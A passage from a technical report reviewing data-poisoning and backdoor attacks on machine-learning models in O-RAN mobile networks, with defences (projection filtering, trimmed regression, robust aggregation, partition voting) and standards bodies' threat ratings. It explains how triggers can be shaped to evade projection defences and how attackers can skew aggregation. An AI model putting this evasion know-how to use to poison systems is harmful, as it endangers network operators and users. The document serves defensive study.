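An operator who buys a controller from a supplier may have no access to its training data. ORAN-DEFEND, the system built by Uddin and colleagues, therefore tries to remove the trigger from the live KPIs before they reach the controller. It does not inspect the controller's internals or retrain it.

ORAN-DEFEND is similar to the PCA detector. Uddin and colleagues took 2,048 clean windows of KPIs from the existing Colosseum dataset and found the 20 directions in which the windows varied most. For every live window, ORAN-DEFEND passes only the part along those directions to the controller, and it raises an alarm if the remainder is large.

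Two KPIs are enough to show what this can and cannot remove. PRB use and throughput normally rise and fall together, so the main direction of variation is an equal change in both. Suppose the data are scaled to have equal spread:

| Trigger added to (PRB use, throughput) | What remains after projection |
|---|---|
| (+3, −3) | (0, 0) |
| (+3, 0) | (+1.5, +1.5) |
| (+3, +3) | (+3, +3) |

The first trigger breaks the usual relationship and disappears completely. The last one looks like a busier cell and passes through unchanged.

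In the main experiment, ORAN-DEFEND appeared to work perfectly, restoring all of the reward that the controller lost under each of four backdoor attacks. The alarm separated windows with a trigger from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen window with a trigger scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

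However, the researchers constructed the trigger to lie entirely outside normal variation. They started with a realistic distortion of the KPIs (lower data rates and more transmission errors), removed every part of it that lay along the normal directions, and used what was left as the trigger in both training and testing. The result therefore shows that projection removes this kind of trigger, which follows almost directly from the definition of projection, and an attacker has no reason to choose such a trigger.

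Uddin and colleagues also tested the full distortion, which is the more informative experiment. The table's second column gives the length of the part of the trigger outside the normal directions, divided by the length of the whole trigger. The last two columns show how much of the lost reward each defence restored.

| Attack | Trigger outside normal directions | Projection | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
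| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0% | 100% |

Projection failed almost completely against two attacks and mostly failed against a third. (Another table in the paper gives 7.5% instead of 22.1% for SleeperNets.) The alarm was no better than chance against Q-Incept and TrojDRL, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.53, and only slightly better against SleeperNets, at 0.62. In some cases, windows with a trigger had smaller remainders than clean windows, so they looked more normal.

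A small neural network that looked at ratios and other relationships between the KPIs separated windows with a trigger from clean ones perfectly, so the KPIs still contained the information needed to find these triggers. But the network learned from labelled examples of both, and an operator wouldn't have examples of an unknown trigger. The autoencoder in the table is more realistic because it learned only from clean windows. It can represent curved relationships between KPIs as well as straight-line ones, and it restored at least 94% of the lost reward. However, the triggers weren't designed to evade the autoencoder, so the test doesn't show how well it would work against an attacker who expected it.

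The controller in these experiments also makes success look easier than it would be in a working network. It has two actions, and maintaining service is always the right one. A defence that destroyed all the information in the KPIs could still get a perfect score if the controller chose that action by default. This might explain why projection restored all the reward even when the normal directions were estimated from only eight clean samples. The slicing controller has 21 allocations to choose from, so discarding useful information would probably lower its reward visibly.

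Tests in video games had already shown the weakness of projection. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested the method that ORAN-DEFEND extends. In Breakout, where the player knocks out rows of tiles, the method removed a trigger that was a white square in the corner of the screen, but not one that looked like a missing tile. The missing tile resembled normal play, although the game's rules would never produce it in that form.

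Vyas and colleagues then looked for triggers inside the controller's neural network. In another simple game, a detector trained only on clean episodes found up to 92% of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean ones. If one episode in 1,000 contained a trigger, only about 3% of the flagged episodes would actually contain one. Using the detector also requires access to the controller's internal values, which a supplier may not provide.

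ORAN-DEFEND needs clean data to estimate the normal directions. In one test, 10% of the windows used for the estimate contained the distortion. Triggers outside the clean directions still caused no harm. But with the full distortion, the recovery from BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because the trigger had become one of the "normal" directions. (The recovery from Q-Incept rose from zero to 33%, which the paper doesn't explain.) The junk-traffic attack on the backbone network exploited the same weakness. An operator can reduce the risk by recording the clean windows in a closed test cell, but has to record them again when the live network no longer matches them.

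## Tests of training methods that tolerate poisoned data

An operator who cannot tell which records are false can still train the model so that a few false ones have little effect. The operator can ignore the records that fit worst, combine federated updates cautiously, or train several models on separate data and combine their predictions by vote.

### Trimmed regression

Trimmed regression is a form of least squares that leaves out the records that fit worst. The operator decides how many records to leave out, then follows these steps:

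1. Fit the model to all the records.
2. Calculate every record's residual, the difference between its true value and the model's prediction.
3. Leave out the chosen number of records with the largest residuals and refit the model to the rest.
4. Recalculate the residuals of all the records, including those left out, and repeat until the same records stay out.

The earlier example has 990 clean points around a line with a slope of 2, and ten false points at x = 4, y = −4. If the clean points lie almost exactly on the line and their *x* values follow a normal distribution, the first fit has a slope of 1.58. It misses the false points by about 10 and the clean ones by less than 2, so leaving out the ten points with the largest residuals restores the slope to 2. The method still works with 100 false points if 100 points are left out. With 200 false points (17% of the enlarged dataset), it fails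 because the first fit is so bad that the largest residuals belong to clean points.

Much smaller amounts of poison can survive if they have high leverage. If the ten false points are at x = 50, y = −50, they have 96% of the leverage and pull the first fit to a slope of −0.89. That line misses them by 5.7, but it misses about 47 clean points by more. The method therefore leaves out ten clean points, and the slope gets slightly worse, at −0.90. Further rounds don't help.

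A range check on *x* would prevent this. Another remedy is to start from many small random samples and keep the final fit with the smallest residuals. If 1% of the records are false, 82% of samples of 20 records are clean, meaning they contain no false records, and a line fitted to a clean sample misses the distant points by 150. Clean samples are rarer for larger models, because each sample needs at least as many records as the model has parameters. With 160 parameters and 10% false records, only about one sample in 20 million would be clean.

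Trimming doesn't help when the model fits the false records well, so it is a poor defence against backdoors. In the earlier example with an unused input, the single false record had a residual of zero. Trimming would also miss the attack that lowers every record for one busy hour by 5 units, because those records are consistent with each other.

The method can also remove the wrong records when nobody is attacking. With eight weeks of hourly readings, leaving out the worst-fitting 1% removes 13 readings. Those could easily be from the hours during a few concerts, which the operator most needs to forecast.

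### Combining updates from base stations that differ

In federated learning, the server can use the protections from the forecasting experiments, such as taking medians, limiting the size of updates or rejecting updates far from the others. It can also drop the highest and lowest values of each parameter and average the rest. All these rules work best when honest participants send similar updates, but honest base stations serve different places, so their updates can differ.

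Suppose eight base stations in residential areas each raise a parameter by 1, and two in a business district each lower it by 3. The average change is 0.2 and the median is 1. Using the median removes the influence of the two business stations even though their data isn't poisoned, so the shared model may forecast office traffic badly.

An attacker can also do more harm when honest stations differ more from one another. Suppose 20 of 100 stations are malicious and all send a value below every honest one. The median of the 100 values is then the 37.5th percentile of the honest values. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the median has moved by 0.32 standard deviations. This shift is small when the honest values are close together, but it is 30 times as large if they are 30 times as spread out. The attackers can also shift the median in the same direction in every round. Global-local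 inconsistency detection, the defence described earlier for traffic forecasting, has a similar problem because its cut-off widens as the updates become more varied.

The server could group similar stations and combine updates only within each group, but an attacker needs fewer stations to control a small group. If the server divided those 100 stations at random into 20 groups of five, on average about one group would have a malicious majority. An attacker who could choose which stations to compromise would gain a majority in more groups.

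Backdoors are also hard for these methods to handle. A backdoor barely changes the model's ordinary behaviour, so a station that trains on data with a rare trigger may send an update close to those from honest stations.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method that gives a guarantee for each prediction. The operator computes a hash of each training record, which is a number that depends only on the record's contents, and divides it by *k*. The remainder determines which of *k* parts the record goes into. The operator then trains one classifier on each part, and the prediction is the class that gets the most votes.

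A false record enters only one part and cannot move any other record to a different part. Levine and Feizi also make the training repeatable by sorting the records in each part and fixing the random seed. The classifiers for the other parts are therefore the same as they would have been without the false record, so the attacker changes at most one vote. Removing a record also changes at most one vote.

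Suppose the winning class has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*. The most damaging change moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After *m* insertions or removals the gap is at least

a − b − 2m

so the prediction cannot change while *m* is less than (a − b)/2. (If *m* equals that number, the result could be a tie, which a fixed rule settles.)

If all 15 classifiers agree, inserting or removing seven records still leaves a vote of at least 8 to 7. The guarantee, or certificate, therefore covers seven such changes, which is 0.014% of a dataset of 50,000 records. If the vote is 10 to 5, it covers only two. Altering a record counts as two changes, because its hash may change and move it from one part to another, so a certificate for seven changes covers only three altered records.

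The certificate requires no assumption about what clean data look like or how the attacker chose the false records. However, it guarantees only that the poison did not change the prediction, which may still be wrong. For a backdoor, the relevant votes are those on the input with the trigger, and the certificate is useful only if the trigger would not have fooled classifiers trained on clean data.

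Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The last column gives the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images were both classified correctly and certified.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
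| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Splitting the data into more parts raises the largest possible certificate, which is about half the number of parts, but leaves each classifier with less data. Digits are so easy to learn that 50 images per part are enough. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of parts from 50 to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the certificate. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* is true, splitting the data gives protection within a constant factor of the best possible, provided each part uses the most data-efficient learner.

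The certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Each classifier can then learn features from all the data without labels, and use only the labels in its own part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this method certified half the test images against 392 changed labels, with an accuracy of 89.0%. This method would suit an operator who trusts the KPIs but not the process that labels them.

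For network data, the operator has to choose carefully what to hash. If a forecaster takes 24 hourly values as input, one false reading appears in 25 training examples, and hashing each example would scatter these across nearly all of 15 parts. A single false reading could then affect more parts than the certificate allows. If the operator instead assigns whole base stations to parts, and attackers can't fake a station's identity, the certificate applies to the number of malicious stations. Seven malicious stations could not overturn a unanimous vote of 15 classifiers, however many false records they sent.

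Dividing the data by date gives a guarantee based on how long an attack lasts. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* develops this idea for models that an operator regularly retrains on new data. In a simple version, 15 classifiers vote on each result, and each learns from a different two-day block of a 30-day month. An attack lasting up to 13 consecutive days reaches at most seven classifiers, even if it falsifies every record on those days. A slow attack that lasts for weeks could still corrupt a majority, and classifiers trained on older days may be out of date.

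An operator can combine forecasters by taking the median of their forecasts, since they can't vote for a class. If an attacker controls seven of 15 forecasters, the median lies between the lowest and highest of the other eight forecasts. If those eight differ widely, the median could still be low enough to cause overloads.

### Why the observed protection exceeds the guarantee

Losada and colleagues tested the method with 15 parts on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Accuracy stayed near 80% when they poisoned between 5% and 40% of the images. They also measured targeted misclassification, the share of attacked images that a model gets right after clean training but wrong after poisoning. This share stayed below 1% with up to 15% of the training images poisoned and rose to 28% when 40% were poisoned.

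Fifteen per cent is 7,500 images, more than 1,000 times the seven that the certificate can cover. The certificate assumes the worst case, in which one false record can change a classifier's vote, but in practice it usually takes many. That can't fully explain the gap, because at 15% each part contains about 500 poisoned images among its 3,333, so there is no majority of clean parts to outvote the others.

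*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) offers an explanation. Splitting the data leaves the poisoned fraction in each part about the same but divides the number of poisoned records by the number of parts. With too few poisoned examples, a model may memorise them without learning to respond to the trigger in other images. Wang and Feizi tested this on 1.28 million images, each 64 pixels wide, with black squares as triggers. The table gives the attack success rates.

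| Trigger | Poisoned images | One model | 16 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 (0.0025%) | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 (0.01%) | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 1,281 (0.1%) | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| One pixel | 1,281 (0.1%) | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| One pixel | 3,843 (0.3%) | 80.9% | 2.1% |

The single pixel is hard to learn, and 80 poisoned images in each part were not enough to teach it. The same number was plenty for the large square, and splitting the data made almost no difference there.

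Wang and Feizi point out that splitting the data by hash gives no protection beyond the certificate if an attack depends only on the poisoned fraction. Many degradation attacks are close to this case. The method is therefore more promising against backdoors, especially those with triggers that are hard to learn. Assigning all of each base station's records to one part could help more against degradation, since one station's false records would then affect only one classifier.

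Losada and colleagues' results may also be too favourable, because they chose 15 parts after trying different numbers against the attack with 20% of the images poisoned. An operator wouldn't have a copy of the real attack to test against. Wang and Feizi suggest choosing the number without a copy of the attack, by training a single classifier on a small share of the data and checking whether it is still accurate enough.

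An attacker who could choose which parts their records went into would also do better. Putting all the poison in eight of the 15 parts would almost double the amount in each, and the attacker could still win the vote. Wang and Feizi make it harder to choose the parts by using a hash with random weights.

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticises evaluations that average an attack's success over randomly chosen targets, because this obscures the worst case. Even if attacks on a defended model have a low average success rate, a few inputs could still be easy to attack.

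### Accuracy, delay and energy

The loss of accuracy depends on how hard the task is. With 16 parts, the accuracy of Wang and Feizi's classifier, which had to choose among 1,000 classes, fell from 52.5% to 18.3%, too low for most purposes. When they counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the classifier's top 100 choices, accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 83.2%. A traffic classifier with four classes would probably lose less accuracy than the drop to 18.3% suggests, but none of these experiments tested this on network data.

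Training several models can take little computing time because each record still goes into only one of them. Wang and Feizi made each network narrower as the number of parts grew, and training time fell from 5.3 hours for one model to 2.9 hours for 16. Classification became slower, with 50,000 images taking 119 seconds instead of 15, or 78 instead of 14 with larger batches. An xApp may have only 10 milliseconds to act. Fifteen copies of a small controller might still be fast enough, but Losada and colleagues did not test delay and warn that few defences can meet O-RAN's time limits.

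The study compared the energy used with 15 parts and with 500. Using 500 parts took over 200 watt-hours more, an increase of just over 10%, and accuracy fell to about 50%. The poisoned fraction had no clear effect on energy use. The study did not report the energy for training one ordinary model, so the results don't show how much energy the defence adds. They also leave out the energy for running 15 models on every input after training, which could matter more in a network that makes decisions all day.

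The table compares the three approaches. The entries on delay and energy for the first two follow from how the methods work, not from measurements.

| | Trimmed regression | Robust combination of updates | Splitting and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | Worse on rare events | Worse for unusual cells | Worse, especially on hard tasks |
| Delay in use | None | None | Up to one extra prediction per added part |
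| Energy | Several fits instead of one | A little more at the server | Similar for training, more in use |
| Degradation attacks | Helps if false records fit badly | Helps if honest updates are similar | Little beyond the certificate if poison is spread evenly |
| Backdoors | Little help if the trigger is rare | Unreliable | Helps if the trigger is hard to learn |

### Certificates for intrusion detectors

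Some developers of intrusion detectors report much stronger guarantees. MambaShield, from the Russian nuclear university MEPhI, detects intrusions in sequences such as network logs. According to CNews' *В МИФИ разработана архитектура нейросети, устойчивая к «отравлениям»*, its developers proved that accuracy stays above 97% even when 30% of the training data is poisoned. They published the work in the journal *Expert Systems with Applications*.

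The system trains several "teacher" models, each to resist one type of attack, such as false labels or backdoors. A smaller model then learns from all of them. Another component uses reinforcement learning to adjust the defence as attacks change. The developers tested the system on three collections of recorded attack traffic and reported 99.1% accuracy, which fell by 2% to 3% under attack, compared with 18% to 20% for ordinary models. They also found it 4.2 times as fast as a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. CNews gives no energy figures.

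CNews calls the guarantee "PAC-Bayesian" without stating its assumptions. In general, a PAC-Bayesian bound limits a model's average error, with high probability, on data from the same distribution as the clean training data. The certificate, by contrast, covers a single prediction. The bound can fail if the data drift away from that distribution. The guarantee also requires an assumption about the poison or the clean data, because a simple example shows that no method can guarantee 97% against every attack of this size.

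Suppose 30% of the training set is genuine flows of one kind, correctly labelled benign, and the attacker's 30% is identical flows labelled malicious. The dataset would look the same if those flows were really malicious and the attacker had supplied the benign labels, so the unavoidable error described earlier applies here too. These flows make up 43% of the clean traffic (30 out of 70), so a detector that guesses at random on them gets about 21% of all clean traffic wrong, and any other rule does at least as badly in one of the two cases. Without other trusted information, therefore, no method can guarantee accuracy above about 79%.

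The 97% figure could still be correct under narrower assumptions, such as an attacker who can alter records only slightly or two classes that are always far apart. An operator would need to know whether those assumptions hold in its network. The measured results are also close to the limit, since a drop of 3 percentage points from 99.1% would leave 96.1%. That would not necessarily contradict the guarantee, because CNews does not give the poisoned fraction in that test.

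Even a guaranteed accuracy of 97% may be of little use in intrusion detection, because attacks are so rare that a detector could miss most of them and still be that accurate. A useful guarantee would cover recall, the share of attacks detected.

MambaShield's design doesn't remove the risk either. MambaShield is a state space model, a type of model that carries a summary of earlier inputs forward through a sequence. Slutzky et al. (2025), in *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned*, found that adding certain training examples can stop such models from generalising to new data, even when every label is correct. They did not test MambaShield, which uses a selective version of the design and may behave differently.

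## Evidence from real networks: access, incidents and standards

The experiments described so far gave the attacker access to the training data. In a real network, the attacker would first have to get that access, and how much data they could alter would depend on what they had broken into.

### Routes to the training data

The table uses the earlier example of 100 cells with one base station each, and assumes 50 active phones per cell. The last column gives the closest match among the experiments described earlier.

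| What the attacker controls | Data the attacker could alter | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ten phones | 0.2% of all phone reports, or 20% of one cell's | Jamming during training, in a simulation |
| One base station | 1% of all records, but everything from its own cell | Poisoned forecasters and sleep controllers, with 15% to 20% of stations malicious |
| A RIC's shared database | Every stored record from the cells it serves | None (threat analysis only) |
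| A third-party application | Anything from nothing to the whole training set | None (threat analysis only) |
| A public dataset | Every record the operator takes from it | Backdoors in models trained on altered public data |
| A purchased model | All of its training data | Backdoored controller on an emulated network |

Phones are the easiest of these to get, but they can falsify only some of the data. A phone measures signal strength itself, so altered software could report any value. The base station counts the PRBs in use, and a phone can change that count only by actually using the network. An attacker with ten phones could push a load forecast up by downloading large files every evening, but couldn't remove other people's traffic from the records. This attacker is therefore mostly limited to making forecasts too high, and in the capacity example, a forecast 5 units too high did less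 harm than one 5 units too low.

3GPP, the group that writes the main mobile network standards, considered false reports from phones in its draft *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* (2022). The draft covers models that save energy, balance load and manage handovers. An attacker may not know which of these models or which algorithm an operator uses, and may have no way to tell whether the attack is working. Habler and colleagues assume that an attacker can learn a little more from phones, because each phone experiences the model's decisions about it. But if the operator retrains the model only every few weeks, the attacker would have to link a change in handovers to false reports sent long before.

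The difficulty with attacking through base stations is controlling enough of them. The forecasting experiments assumed that 20 of 100 were malicious, which would mean 2,000 in a network of 10,000. An attacker is unlikely to break into that many one at a time, but a single supplier's software could run on all of them. One malicious station can also affect models at other stations. According to *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025), a report from the European telecoms standards body ETSI, a base station may train a model partly on data from its neighbours, such as records of where phones have been.

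An attacker who broke into a shared database could reach more data at once. Habler and colleagues note that O-RAN applications can read from and write to shared storage. If the operator later trains on those records, an attacker with write access could poison data from every cell that the RIC serves. The central management system is an even more valuable target, because it has a view of the whole network and is usually where models are trained, according to Mayhoub and colleagues. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) lists among its threats an insider who uses authorised access to poison the training data stored in that system.

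A third-party application's access depends on what it does. Habler and colleagues assume that a malicious developer controls only their own application. An application that prepares data or trains models can alter the training data. One that only reads KPIs can't do this directly, though its predictions and decisions could still end up in another model's training data.

False records in a public dataset could reach many models at once. Two of the controller experiments used the same Colosseum dataset, and three of the forecasting experiments used records from Milan. Those were research projects, though, and an operator can train on its own records. Further training on clean data may also weaken a backdoor, as it did in the language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues, but nobody knows whether it would do so in a small network model.

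The supplier of a purchased model has the most control, as in the xApp experiment. Habler and colleagues describe this attacker inconsistently. In their text, data and model suppliers have full control over training, but in their table, these suppliers can only falsify readings from devices. The description in the text is more plausible for a supplier that trains the model.

### Requirements and advice

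Much of the official work on poisoning describes the threat without requiring anyone to act. 3GPP's November 2022 draft, which had no formal approval, set no requirement. It left countermeasures to whoever builds the system, because the effect of poisoning depends on the model.

ETSI's report is also only informative. It warns that a poisoned load-balancing model could overload chosen cells when a trigger appears, and that a poisoned fault-finding model could identify the wrong cause and distract engineers from a second attack. ETSI suggests training on adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors) and combining several models. The second suggestion is too vague to help much against poisoning. Unlike the models in the voting method, models trained on the same poisoned records can all learn the same backdoor.

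The O-RAN ALLIANCE publishes requirements as well as advice. In 2024, its security group added 39 machine-learning threats to its threat report, and then wrote new requirements to address them (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2025). The O-RAN ALLIANCE's 2026 update lists "data poisoning prevention" among the mandatory requirements, along with secure sourcing and cleaning of data. The update leaves the details to the full specification and doesn't specify how much poisoned data a model must withstand.

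The alliance is setting up a programme in which outside laboratories can test equipment against its requirements and certify it. For 2026 it planned test specifications for two parts of the base station and for the central management system, but not for the near-real-time RIC, which runs the xApps.

The threat report contains no requirements, but it does rate the risks. The ratings below are from the version of December 2024.

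| Threat | Severity | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting or changing training samples | High | Low | Medium |
| Assigning false labels | High | Low | Medium |
| Poisoning through a compromised data source | High | Medium | High |
| Slow poisoning with full knowledge of the model | High | Medium | High |
| Poisoned training data from the supply chain | High | Medium | High |
| Dormant backdoor in a supplied model | High | Low | Medium |
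| Manipulated feedback while the model is in use | High | Medium | High |

The first and third rows describe almost the same attack. The first is very close to NIST's definition of data poisoning, yet the alliance classifies it as "input manipulation" and rates it less likely than the attacks it classifies as "data poisoning". The alliance also assigns the same likelihood whether the attacker has full knowledge of the model or knows only its inputs and outputs, though full knowledge should be harder to obtain. It based the likelihoods on its judgement of how much skill an attack takes and did not calculate them from incidents.

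Some of the reasoning was also out of date within months. According to several entries, the alliance had not yet specified any security for R1, the interface through which rApps get their data, but by March 2025 its list of requirements included encryption and authentication for it. In 2026 the alliance planned to revise the risk analysis to account for newer protections like these.

Encryption and authentication stop outsiders from changing a report in transit, but a compromised base station can still send false KPIs over a secure connection under its real identity. 3GPP and ETSI both note that the data from phones and base stations stays inside the mobile network. That protects users' privacy but doesn't keep false data out of the training set.

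### Incidents and operators' priorities

The O-RAN ALLIANCE reports that successful attacks on telecoms by malicious insiders working for nation states increased in 2024. This makes the insider attacker described in its threat report more credible, but the alliance gives no figures and doesn't say whether any of these insiders accessed or changed training data.

3GPP's draft cites no case of poisoning in an operator's network. ETSI's chapter on vulnerabilities cites a research demonstration as its evidence of poisoning, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE's entries on data poisoning describe what an attacker could do but give no example of an actual attack.

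A lack of public cases would be weak evidence that attacks are rare. To confirm an attack, an operator would have to notice that a model had got worse, rule out ordinary drift, find the false records and show that somebody had planted them. Operators can easily mistake a harmful bias for drift, as in the capacity example, and they usually respond to drift by retraining on recent data. If the attacker had already stopped, retraining would fix the model, and nobody would have a reason to investigate. A backdoor that the attacker hasn't triggered yet would cause no visible harm.

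If attackers had poisoned models in 20 networks, and each attack had a 5% chance of being recognised and made public, there would still be a 36% chance of no public cases. If each attack had a 50% chance, the chance of no public cases would be about one in a million. The absence of public cases is therefore good evidence against frequent, obvious attacks but provides little evidence about hidden ones.

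There has also been little time for incidents in O-RAN networks. The O-RAN ALLIANCE polled its member operators in early 2025 and concluded from their priorities that they were moving from evaluating O-RAN to deploying it. The poll also produced six security priorities, including stronger encryption, product certification and the management of digital certificates. None of them mentions machine learning or training data. This doesn't mean that operators consider poisoning unlikely, since they may have more urgent problems and the alliance had already added requirements for machine learning in 2024.

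### The case for a modest risk

Because O-RAN requires offline training, Lacava and colleagues thought an attacker with access only to the data was unlikely. Offline training gives the operator time to inspect the data and test the model before deployment. If the test data are clean, an engineer who reviews the results could block a model that a degradation attack has made much worse.

Ordinary security measures also help. *AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks* (2024), a presentation published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises operators to assess the threats to their models and to begin with traditional security controls. Such controls, which include limiting who can write to a training database, are a sensible place to start because most of the routes in the table begin with a break-in or misused access.

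A backdoor is harder still to use, because the attacker needs access to the live inputs as well as the training data. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of reaching each, the chance of reaching both is 1%. But one break-in may give access to both, for example through a RIC database that holds live KPIs and also supplies the training set, and the chance is then close to 10%. Degradation attacks need no trigger, so they require access only to the training data.

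### The case for a higher risk

Having more suppliers gives attackers more points of entry. Liyanage, Braeken and colleagues (2022) argue in *Open RAN Security* that spreading control across more components makes more attacks possible. But they add that an operator with full control of the software can isolate a breach and install updates faster.

Using more suppliers of training data can increase the risk of poisoning. Suppose each supplier provides an equal share of the data and has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. With one supplier, there is a 1% chance that an attacker can alter all the data, while with ten there is a 9.6% chance that an attacker can alter at least a tenth of it. The expected share of compromised data is 1% in both cases. But the backdoor in the slicing controller worked when only 1% of the observations were poisoned, so for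 an attack like that, ten suppliers are almost ten times as risky as one.

The protections against a dishonest supplier are also incomplete. O-RAN requires suppliers to sign their applications and the management system to check the signatures. A signature shows who supplied the software and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but a supplier can sign a backdoored model too. In 2026 the O-RAN ALLIANCE still listed supply-chain protections among the areas needing further specifications.

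Automatic retraining would weaken the argument that offline training protects models from poisoning, because nobody would review the new records and errors could carry over from one model to the next. Sharing data between applications and base stations could then spread false records to models that the attacker could not reach directly.

The two estimates differ mainly in the attacker they assume. Access controls and ignorance of the model are good reasons to expect little harm from an attacker who controls a few phones. They offer little protection against a supplier or an insider, who may already have permission to change the data and know how the operator will use it. The risk from those attackers depends more on whether anyone else checks the data and tests the model before it controls a live network.
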